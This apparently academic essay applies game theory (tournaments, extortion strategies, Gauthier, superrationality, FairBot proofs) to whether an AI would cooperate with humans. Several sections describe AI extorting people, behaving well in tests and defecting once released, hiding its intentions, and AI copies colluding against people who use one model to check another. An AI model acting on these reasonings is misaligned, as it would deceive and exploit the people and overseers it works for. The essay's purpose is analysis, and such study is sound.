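Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to find out which policies do well in practice. He received 14 entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself, and against a program that moved at random. The winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that each player earns when both cooperate throughout.

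Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time each game had a small chance of ending after every round, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round. The entrants knew Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, and many tried to beat it, but it won again.

Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. It won by sustaining long runs of mutual cooperation with many different programs, while the more aggressive entries did badly against one another. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod identified four properties of successful strategies. They are never the first to defect, they retaliate, they return to cooperating once the other player does, and they are easy to understand.

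Tit for Tat's success depended partly on its opponents. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It finished 24th in the second tournament. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in every kind. Tit for Tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

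### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that one player can force an unfair division of the gains, whatever the other player does. This was much less comforting than the lesson many people had drawn from the tournaments for three decades, that decency benefits players who meet repeatedly.

The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. In one of their examples, the extorting player cooperates with these probabilities:

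| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These numbers look like a slightly stingy Tit for Tat. Press and Dyson chose them so that the extortioner's long-run average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the other player's. The other player can lower the extortioner's score only by lowering their own. Their best response is to cooperate in every round, although the extortioner will then defect in 4 of every 11 rounds and average 3.73 to the victim's 1.91. Tit for Tat is the special case of the same mathematical family in which the two gains are equal. A longer memory doesn't help the victim, because for any policy that uses more of the past, some short-memory policy does at least as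 well against the extortioner.

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of victim. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score without considering what the other player is thinking. It drifts towards full cooperation and is exploited. A player with a theory of mind understands that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it. This player can refuse to cooperate, accepting a lower score in the hope of better terms. The contest then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extortioner is paying attention. If both players know about such strategies, they can agree to fix each other's scores at the fair value of 3.

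This matters a great deal when one mind is much more capable than the other. An AI that modelled people well might find terms they would keep accepting because all their alternatives were worse. Both sides would still do better than under mutual defection, so this would count as cooperation, and self-interest would give the AI no reason to offer more. People could also extort an AI, since one that merely learned which responses gave it the highest payoff would be an evolutionary player in Press and Dyson's sense.

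Two extortioners who meet both end up defecting and get 1 each, which makes it hard for extortion to take over a population. In simulations reported in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it, because extortioners in the same population then never play each other. Humans and AI systems would be separate populations in this sense.

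### How people respond to extortion

People do not behave quite like Press and Dyson's evolutionary players. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate and others were generous, meaning the generous ones encouraged cooperation but let the other player come out ahead. Against either kind, the students would earn the most by always cooperating.

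The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. But the students cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% with the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more as a result. Refusing to cooperate cost the students money, though it cost the extortionate programs about 2.6 times as much. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

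Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time and had expected fairness from an opponent they believed was human. They tested 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The extortionate program didn't outscore the generous one in any other condition.

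So people seem to put up with more from a machine once they have learned that resistance doesn't help. That is worrying, although the program in this experiment was fixed, so resistance could not have changed it. People might hold out longer against an AI that could respond to them.

Unequal power also encourages people to extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) put students in groups where one member played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of two others. In some groups, this central player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting to play. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, and their partners earned 16.1. Even so, the other 16 powerful players chose not to extort, although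 they earned only 22.1 cents.

A player with a good reputation can still exploit others. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied a related game in which only one of the two players could extort the other. When partners could see how often that player had cooperated in the past, between a third and three fifths of such players earned more than full cooperation would have given them, depending on how they entered their choices. When partners could see only the last move, none did. A player who reliably cooperates three times out of four can be worth dealing with, and a partner who sees the whole record can hold the player to that rate but may not get a better one.

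### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Every argument so far depends on what will happen in later rounds. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be rational even in a single prisoner's dilemma with no reputation at stake. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option with the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates, on roughly fair terms, with those it expects to do the same, even when it could gain by cheating them, and defects against everybody else.

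Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers would do better overall because others would let them into agreements that exclude known cheats. His argument is about which disposition it is rational to have, and he thought it is also rational to act on such a disposition. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the result as a justification of moral behaviour "from instrumental rationality alone".

How well each disposition does depends on whether agents can tell them apart. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and gets exploited. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Gauthier set the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0. If c is the payoff from mutual cooperation and d the payoff from mutual defection, constrained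 maximisation is the better disposition when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/(r(c − d)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the exploiters that a constrained maximiser will meet, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

To apply this to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, divide each by 5, which gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first term is then 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the condition becomes

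p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition (p) has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being exploited (q). If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 6.5, and if one in a hundred is, it must exceed 51.5. In the half-and-half population, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.34 and straightforward maximisers 0.28. If q rises to 0.4, straightforward maximisers do better, averaging 0.36 against 0.32.

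This improves on Hobbes's reply by specifying how reliable recognition has to be. It also shows that honest agents may have trouble establishing themselves in a population of cheats, even if they would do very well once common.

### Why not just seem cooperative?

The Foole can reply that if the benefits come from being accepted as a partner, looking like a constrained maximiser should be enough. Someone who looked trustworthy but cheated whenever it was safe would get all the benefits of cooperation plus the gains from cheating.

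Gauthier replied that people can't reliably fake a cooperative disposition. He called people "translucent", meaning that others can do better than guess at their dispositions but can't be certain of them. A person who intends to cheat will sometimes give it away, and the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. He added that constrained maximisers have a strong reason to get better at detecting cheats, because their disposition is worth having only if they can detect them.

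If cheats could imitate constrained maximisers perfectly, p and q would be equal and their ratio would be 1, which is below the minimum of 2 that the inequality requires in any population. Gauthier's assumption that they can't is plausible for human beings who know each other well, but much less so for strangers. It is also doubtful for an artificial mind, which need not blush or hesitate and might be far better at predicting people than they are at predicting it. If humans couldn't tell a sincere AI from an insincere one, the AI would gain nothing from being sincere, so Gauthier's argument would give it a reason to be trustworthy only if somebody found a way to check its sincerity.

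Another objection grants that the disposition is worth having but denies that it is rational to act on. Suppose a villager can keep bandits away only by becoming the sort of person who would burn down his own house if they robbed him. That might be a good disposition to acquire, but if the bandits robbed him anyway, burning the house would be absurd. In a later article, "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier distinguished keeping a bargain from carrying out a failed threat. An agent who keeps her side of a bargain still ends up better off than if nobody had trusted her, with a payoff of 3 instead of 1, while the villager who burns his house ends up worse off than if he had never made the threat.

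That difference is real and explains why keeping a promise seems sensible but carrying out the threat does not. It may not convince the Foole, however. Once the other player has cooperated, he is choosing between 3 and 5, and he will ask why he should compare either number with the 1 he might have got earlier.

### Waser's case for a general rule

Mark Waser, a researcher at the Digital Wisdom Institute, has applied this kind of argument to AI. He holds that a self-interested AI would adopt cooperation as a general rule, without working out in each case whether cooperating would benefit it. In *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* (2011), he described benevolence as a drive that intelligent systems will have unless something counteracts it, much as they can be expected to preserve themselves whatever their goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with other agents' help, and harder if they are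 trying to stop you.

The case for a general rule of cooperation is that short-sighted selfishness is risky. An agent can't foresee whose help it will need, and a reputation for exploiting people when it is convenient may be hard to lose. Conflicts can also grow out of errors. Waser's slides for a 2014 talk, *Selfishness, Interdependence and the Algorithmic Execution of Entity-Derived Intentions*, describe a tragedy in which one side misinterprets a mistake and both sides escalate to "thoughtless Armageddon". A standing policy of cooperation should make such escalation less likely, for the same reason that forgiving strategies cope better with accidental defections than Tit for Tat does.

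Waser was partly answering Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who had argued in 2010 that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox distinguished instrumental benevolence from axiomatic benevolence, which an agent values as an end in itself. An agent is instrumentally benevolent because other agents can monitor, punish and reward it, and Fox warned that humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence.

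Fox's point seems right as far as it goes. A general rule helps an agent that can't easily tell when cheating is safe, but the better an agent becomes at telling, the less it needs the rule. It might follow a narrower rule, such as cooperating with anyone who could ever matter to it. Waser could reply that even a very capable AI would be uncertain about the distant future and other minds it might meet. That would be a reason for caution, but how much depends on the odds and the stakes. An AI might also satisfy the rule by cooperating on terms as lopsided as an extortioner's.

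### Prudence or altruism

Hobbes's covenant-keeper and a selfish player of Tit for Tat are prudent. They treat others well because they expect something in return. Gauthier's constrained maximiser will keep an agreement even when it would gain by breaking it and nobody could retaliate, so people can rely on it when a merely prudent agent would cheat them.

A constrained maximiser still doesn't act for anyone else's sake. A night nurse, for example, could steal a ring from a patient with severe dementia who has no visitors. A kind nurse leaves the ring alone because it belongs to him and he is fond of it. A nurse who is a constrained maximiser with no feelings for the patient would instead consider whether he is party to any bargain that benefits her. He may have nothing to offer, and Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality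 based on mutual advantage. Gauthier could reply that the nurse has agreements with her employer and with other people who may need care one day. Those agreements would protect the patient, but only because of what the employer and those other people can do for the nurse.

Gauthier hoped that people who cooperate on fair terms would come to value cooperation for its own sake, and many probably do. But that depends on human psychology, and another kind of mind could reason about its own advantage without coming to value cooperation this way.

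The disposition he described may be most useful to agents who are already altruists. If the two aid workers caught in a prisoner's dilemma could recognise each other as constrained maximisers, both would cooperate, and more malaria patients and hungry families would get help. But the aid workers' concern for those people would have to come from something other than this disposition.

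## The view that agents who reason alike should cooperate

Gauthier's agents have to recognise one another before they can cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter thought good reasoners need less, because each can predict the others' choices by working out its own. His argument doesn't rely on kindness or the players meeting again. Computer scientists have since proved a version of it for programs that read each other's code, but an AI and the humans it deals with are in a very different position.

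### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect. Each reply counted as a move against all nineteen other players, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing. Hofstadter told the players not to consult anyone and to make as much money as they could for themselves without trying to beat the others. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the *Scientific American* column that describes the game.

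He hoped that everyone would choose C, but fourteen chose D and only six chose C. Each cooperator got $3 from each of the five other cooperators and nothing from the defectors, for a total of $15. Each defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have got $57, and if all had defected, each would have got $19. Even so, any one of the six cooperators would have got $39 instead of $15 by defecting.

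One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Axelrod, who had run the computer tournaments, defected without hesitation because the game had only one round. The cooperators Hofstadter quoted did not use his argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another player didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third flipped a coin. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that reasoning leads people to cooperate. Hofstadter wished he had stressed in the letter how rational all the players were, but it is hard to know whether that would have changed much.

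### The argument from arithmetic

Hofstadter compared the dilemma to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the dilemma also has one rational answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it. They will each get $57 if they all cooperate and $19 if they all defect, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do the same.

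He also asked whether superrational players might do better by choosing at random. If both players in a two-person game cooperate with the same probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − p². This rises steadily from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1, so they should cooperate with certainty.

A defector can agree that everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, but still maintain that the answer is to defect, because defecting gives a player a better result whatever the others do. Everyone would benefit if cooperation were rational, but that doesn't show that it is. Similarly, promising pupils a prize if 507 divided by 13 is 40 wouldn't change the answer from 39. To answer the defector, Hofstadter must also claim that a player should compare the options by supposing that everyone else's choice would change along with her own. Decision theorists disagree about whether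 she should.

Superrationality may also be fragile. Hofstadter's friend Robert Wolf, a logician who defended defecting, invented a game in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. A player who cares only about the average payoff should hold back only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to do the same. Hofstadter said he would hold back, but he saw that a slight doubt about the others could grow, because each player can expect the others to have the same doubt and worry about it. He suspected that very clever players would be quicker to talk themselves into pressing.

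### Playing against an exact copy

The disagreement is clearest when the other player is a perfect copy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason exactly alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

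Under causal decision theory, an agent compares options by what they would cause. Her choice can't affect her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory compares options by how well the agent could expect to do if she learned that she had chosen each one. An agent who follows it cooperates with her twin. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could conclude that her twin had too and expect $1,000,000, but if she learned that she had defected, she could expect only $1,000.

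Evidential reasoning seems right about the twin but leads to odd conclusions elsewhere. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard reading of evidential decision theory, someone who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But abstaining wouldn't protect her. Some defenders of the theory have refined it to avoid this result.

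Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Under this theory, an agent should choose the output that would have the best results if every copy of her decision procedure produced it too. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. The twins' choices likewise depend on the same function, whereas the lesion doesn't depend on anybody's reasoning. A functional decision theorist therefore cooperates with her twin, and also smokes if she likes smoking.

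Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in the theory. The agent has to imagine what would follow if her decision function gave a different output than it does. That is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to be 7000, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such cases. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality. The gap matters a good deal when the other agent is only somewhat similar, though hardly at all when it is an exact copy.

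Causal decision theorists can reply that the twin case rewards irrational people. But their theory has difficulties too, including one that Conitzer found with Caspar Oesterheld. In their example, there are two boxes, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time puts $3 in each box it expects the agent not to choose. The agent may buy one box for $1 and can't choose at random. The box she buys will contain $3 only a quarter of the time, so she loses 25 cents on average. Yet at least one box must seem to her at least 50% likely to contain the money. A causal decision theorist will therefore buy a box, even though she can foresee that she will regret it. Conitzer has also criticised evidential decision theory, so it would be rash to assume that every advanced AI will settle on the theory that favours cooperation.

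### How similar two agents have to be

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions match 80% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a functional decision theorist expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from defecting, so she cooperates. At 70%, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2, so she defects. The break-even point is 5/7, or about 71%. With the payoffs from the twin case, it is barely above 50%, because defecting against a cooperator yields only slightly more than mutual cooperation.

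The agents therefore don't have to be exact copies, but they do have to make the same choice in this particular game because they are following the same reasoning. Two people who agree about nearly everything might still choose differently when one of them has much to gain from cheating.

Language models respond to information about similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in an ordinary one-round dilemma. When the researchers gave the models a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. They switched between 60% and 80%, roughly where the calculation above would put the threshold for Hofstadter's payoffs. This looks like superrational reasoning, but some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information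 in terms of differences instead of similarities. The models also had no way to check the score.

### Programs that read each other's code

Superrational players assume that they reason alike, but computer programs can check whether they do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

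A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each. If only one does, the other player meets defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, and even for players who compare only what their choices would cause, because a player's choice of program affects what the opponent's program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to earlier work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee.

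This program is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch pointed out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect against it.

A program could instead simulate the other program to find out what it will do, but two such programs might go on simulating each other forever. Oesterheld found a simple way to prevent this, which Conitzer also describes. With some small probability, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it does whatever the other program would do against it. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating further. Each earlier simulation copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

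### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proofs are reliable, no opponent can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect.

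In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The formal system here is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

The theorem has a short proof. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then P is true", which logicians can construct by giving sentences code numbers. Suppose that S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical. From S and this fact, it can prove P. So if S has a proof, P has a proof too. By assumption, the system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true, so it can prove that if S has a proof, then P is true. This is S itself, so S has a proof, and therefore P is true. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians,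 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

Now take two FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program's code guarantees that if B has a proof, A is true. The second program's code guarantees that if A has a proof, B is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove A and can prove B.
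3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The proof does not require the two programs to have the same code, or even the same programming language. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch showed that the result still holds for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, if that length is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks this version by computer.

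They also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds kinder than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". When this program meets the length-limited FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. So reasoning alike isn't enough to make two agents cooperate, since what they do depends on which conclusion each is trying to prove.

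FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues thought was a mistake. They preferred PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. They compared an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that happens not to mutate into something worse, since nobody feels obliged to do the virus a favour in return.

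This is discouraging for people who hope to win an AI's cooperation by trusting it. PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that can tell cooperators from defectors and act on the difference. But Barasz and colleagues noted that perfect exchange of source code is artificial, and denied that their results have direct implications for human beings.

### Why an AI might not keep its promises to humans

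Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, and Soares have since argued that humans could not use this kind of cooperation. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a deal in which humans let an AI become a superintelligence in return for a promised share of the universe's resources. They see two possible reasons for the AI to keep its promise, and think neither would make it do so.

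One is a sense of honour. People often keep promises to those who can no longer help or harm them, which is odd from an evolutionary point of view. The usual explanation is that a good reputation is useful, but only in the long run. Natural selection could not easily produce people who keep only the promises that affect their reputation, so it produced a general dislike of lying and cheating. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's numerical settings to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same general dislike. Human honour has also often failed when one side became much stronger. For example, Europeans broke treaties with some Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

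This is a good argument that a mind can be intelligent without having honour. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because developers can train directly for honesty, whereas evolution only favoured leaving more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They don't expect this to hold for a superintelligence, which they compare to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four.

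The other reason to keep a promise is that nobody would have accepted it from an agent who was going to break it. Two superintelligences that can read each other's minds could cooperate for this reason, much as two FairBots do. Humans can't read an AI well enough to tell what it will do once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car. A dealer might be honest with mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and sell broken cars to everyone else. If humans would have released the AI whether or not it was going to keep its promise, the AI loses nothing by breaking the promise. The AI could offer humans tools for checking its sincerity, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

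### How much verification would be enough

Even imperfect verification can give an AI a reason to keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from Derek Parfit in which a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver, who can detect lies with 99% accuracy, will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe, neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives her a reason to pay. The driver predicts this and leaves her behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver rescues her.

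Paying can still be the better policy if the driver is much less perceptive than this. Suppose she judges both travellers who would pay and those who wouldn't correctly with probability a, and that the rescue is worth $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay can expect a × $999,000, and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − a) × $1,000,000, so being someone who pays is better once a is slightly above 50%. More generally, if an agent promises a fraction f of what it gains from a deal, keeping the promise is the better policy when a is greater than 1/(2 − f). For a tenth of the gain, a has to be above 53%, and for half of it, above 67%. A superintelligence that reasoned in this way might therefore have a reason to honour a modest promise even to people who were poor judges of its intentions.

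But a test accurate enough to give the AI an incentive may still be far too inaccurate for the humans to rely on. Suppose that one in ten of the AIs they might build would keep its promise, and that their test is right 90% of the time. Out of a hundred AIs, nine honest ones and nine dishonest ones would pass, so half of those that passed would cheat. If the test were right 99% of the time, about one in twelve of those that passed would cheat. The driver in the desert risks only a wasted trip, whereas humans who released the wrong superintelligence might lose everything.

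Even 53% accuracy may also be very difficult to achieve against an AI that is trying to pass. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change what their programs do without changing anything the other player can observe. They prove that if both players can do this, reading programs makes no difference, and the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The same happens if only one player has this ability, because that player will defect and the other has no reason to cooperate with a defector. So a superintelligence's ability to read humans perfectly would not help if it could also hide its own intentions from them.

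An AI that can tell a test from the real situation can behave well in every test and still defect in the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the AI can't tell the two apart. A real handover of power might be hard to imitate convincingly in a test.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They gave programs partial information about which of eight known programs they were facing, and varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. Programs that needed to be 50% confident could reach full cooperation once the information removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent. Those that needed to be 80% confident required 48%, and those that needed certainty required complete information. These figures are for signals based on the programs' behavior, and the lowest figure for signals based on their code was 7%. So a partial view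 of another agent can sometimes support cooperation. However, each program knew the full list of possible opponents and both sides had the same kind of information, and humans dealing with a superintelligence would have neither advantage.

### Language models that read programs

Language models can already read simple strategies quite well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when almost every name in the code was meaningless.

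Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could see its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers told some copies to avoid deception and others to deceive when it was useful. Only the second group often wrote code mainly to mislead the other player, and they did not score much better than their opponents. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they tended to settle on simple variants of Tit for Tat.

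These models were reading short Python programs. A language model's own choices come from billions of numerical settings, which neither people nor other models can read in this way. An AI could perhaps hand a decision over to a short program that humans can check, but they would still need to know that the program, not the AI, would have control when the time came to keep the promise.

### Whether training on human text makes an AI similar enough

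Language models learn to reason from human writing, so someone might hope that verification is unnecessary. Older models did play somewhat like people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as typical human players in 100-round dilemmas. Most newer models defect in the one-round game, as most of Hofstadter's friends did.

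Hofstadter's argument requires more than similar behaviour, however. The AI would need to think that if its reasoning led it to cheat, the humans' reasoning would have led them to cheat too. Learning from human writing might make it very good at predicting what people will do, but this wouldn't make their choices depend on its own. If they have already let it out of their control, it knows what they chose and can decide separately what to do. Hofstadter would answer that a superrational player cooperates even when the others' replies are already in sealed envelopes on the table, but this assumes that the others faced the same problem and solved it in the same way. People deciding whether to trust a superintelligence face a different problem from a superintelligence deciding whether to betray them.

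The argument applies much better to copies of the same AI, which are close to being psychological twins. That may be bad for humans, because developers sometimes use one AI to check another's work. If the two have goals that people would object to, each may gain if neither reports the other. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma between the AIs, in which mutual cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on the check.

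## The view that an AI should treat humans well in case stronger minds exist

An AI with nothing to fear from humans might still have something to fear or gain from more powerful minds. It could be in a computer simulation whose operators are watching its behaviour, or it could share the universe with older and far more powerful civilisations. Several writers have argued that an AI that took these possibilities seriously would spare humans even if it cared nothing about them. Their argument does not depend on humans being able to read the AI's mind or punish it. But the AI would have to act on beliefs about minds it has never observed, and it is hard to say what those beliefs should be.

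### A pact among superintelligences

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the most ambitious version in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He published it on April Fools' Day, joking that the date lets atheists speculate about God and then say they were kidding.

Alexander started from acausal trade, a bargain between agents that cannot communicate but can predict what the other would agree to. Suppose one superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, and another, in a different universe, wants as many paperclips as possible. Each can work out that the other probably exists and what it would accept. The paperclip maker might then leave a primitive civilisation in its universe alone, and in return the protector would turn an uninhabited star into paperclips.

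Alexander thought superintelligences would find it more efficient to merge their goals than to bargain over each star. Instead of fighting a war that one had a 60% chance of winning, two AIs could both rewrite themselves to pursue a 60–40 mixture of their goals. If superintelligences in every universe did the same, they would all end up pursuing a single weighted average of their goals.

Weights based on strength would leave little for the weak. Alexander addressed this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks a person for $5. On tails, it gives her $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $499,997.50 on average, even though paying just costs her $5 once the coin has landed heads. Alexander suggested that a strong superintelligence might similarly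 give the weak extra weight, because it would have wanted that treatment if it had been weak. The pact's members would then aim for the greatest total satisfaction of their goals, which he identified with the moral law as utilitarians understand it.

Humans have not built a superintelligence that could join, but he thought the pact would still protect them. He reasoned that some members would have had altruistic creators, that humans might later build a member that wanted its creators treated well, and that people who already acted in line with the pact could count as provisional members.

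The step that protects the weak is doubtful, because an AI that already knows it is strong doesn't need that protection itself. It would still protect weaker minds only if it followed something like functional decision theory. The average of the superintelligences' values might also contain little that humans care about, if few superintelligences had humanlike creators. According to a commentary on *The Hour I First Believed* on Issa Rice's wiki, many superintelligences may well come to follow one universal law, but it would look mostly alien to us.

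Heinen (2022) went further and argued that acausal trade is impossible, whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. That seems too strong as a general claim, since two FairBots cooperate without exchanging a message. But each FairBot can read the other's code, while a mind in another universe would have to guess which minds exist before it could predict them.

### Helping those further down the ladder

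Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) presents a more formal idea related to Alexander's. It applies Hofstadter's superrationality to a universe large enough to contain many distant agents who reason alike but want different things. If one of them gives weight to the others' goals, that is evidence that the others are doing the same. The agents must reason similarly enough for this to hold, but they don't need detailed models of each other.

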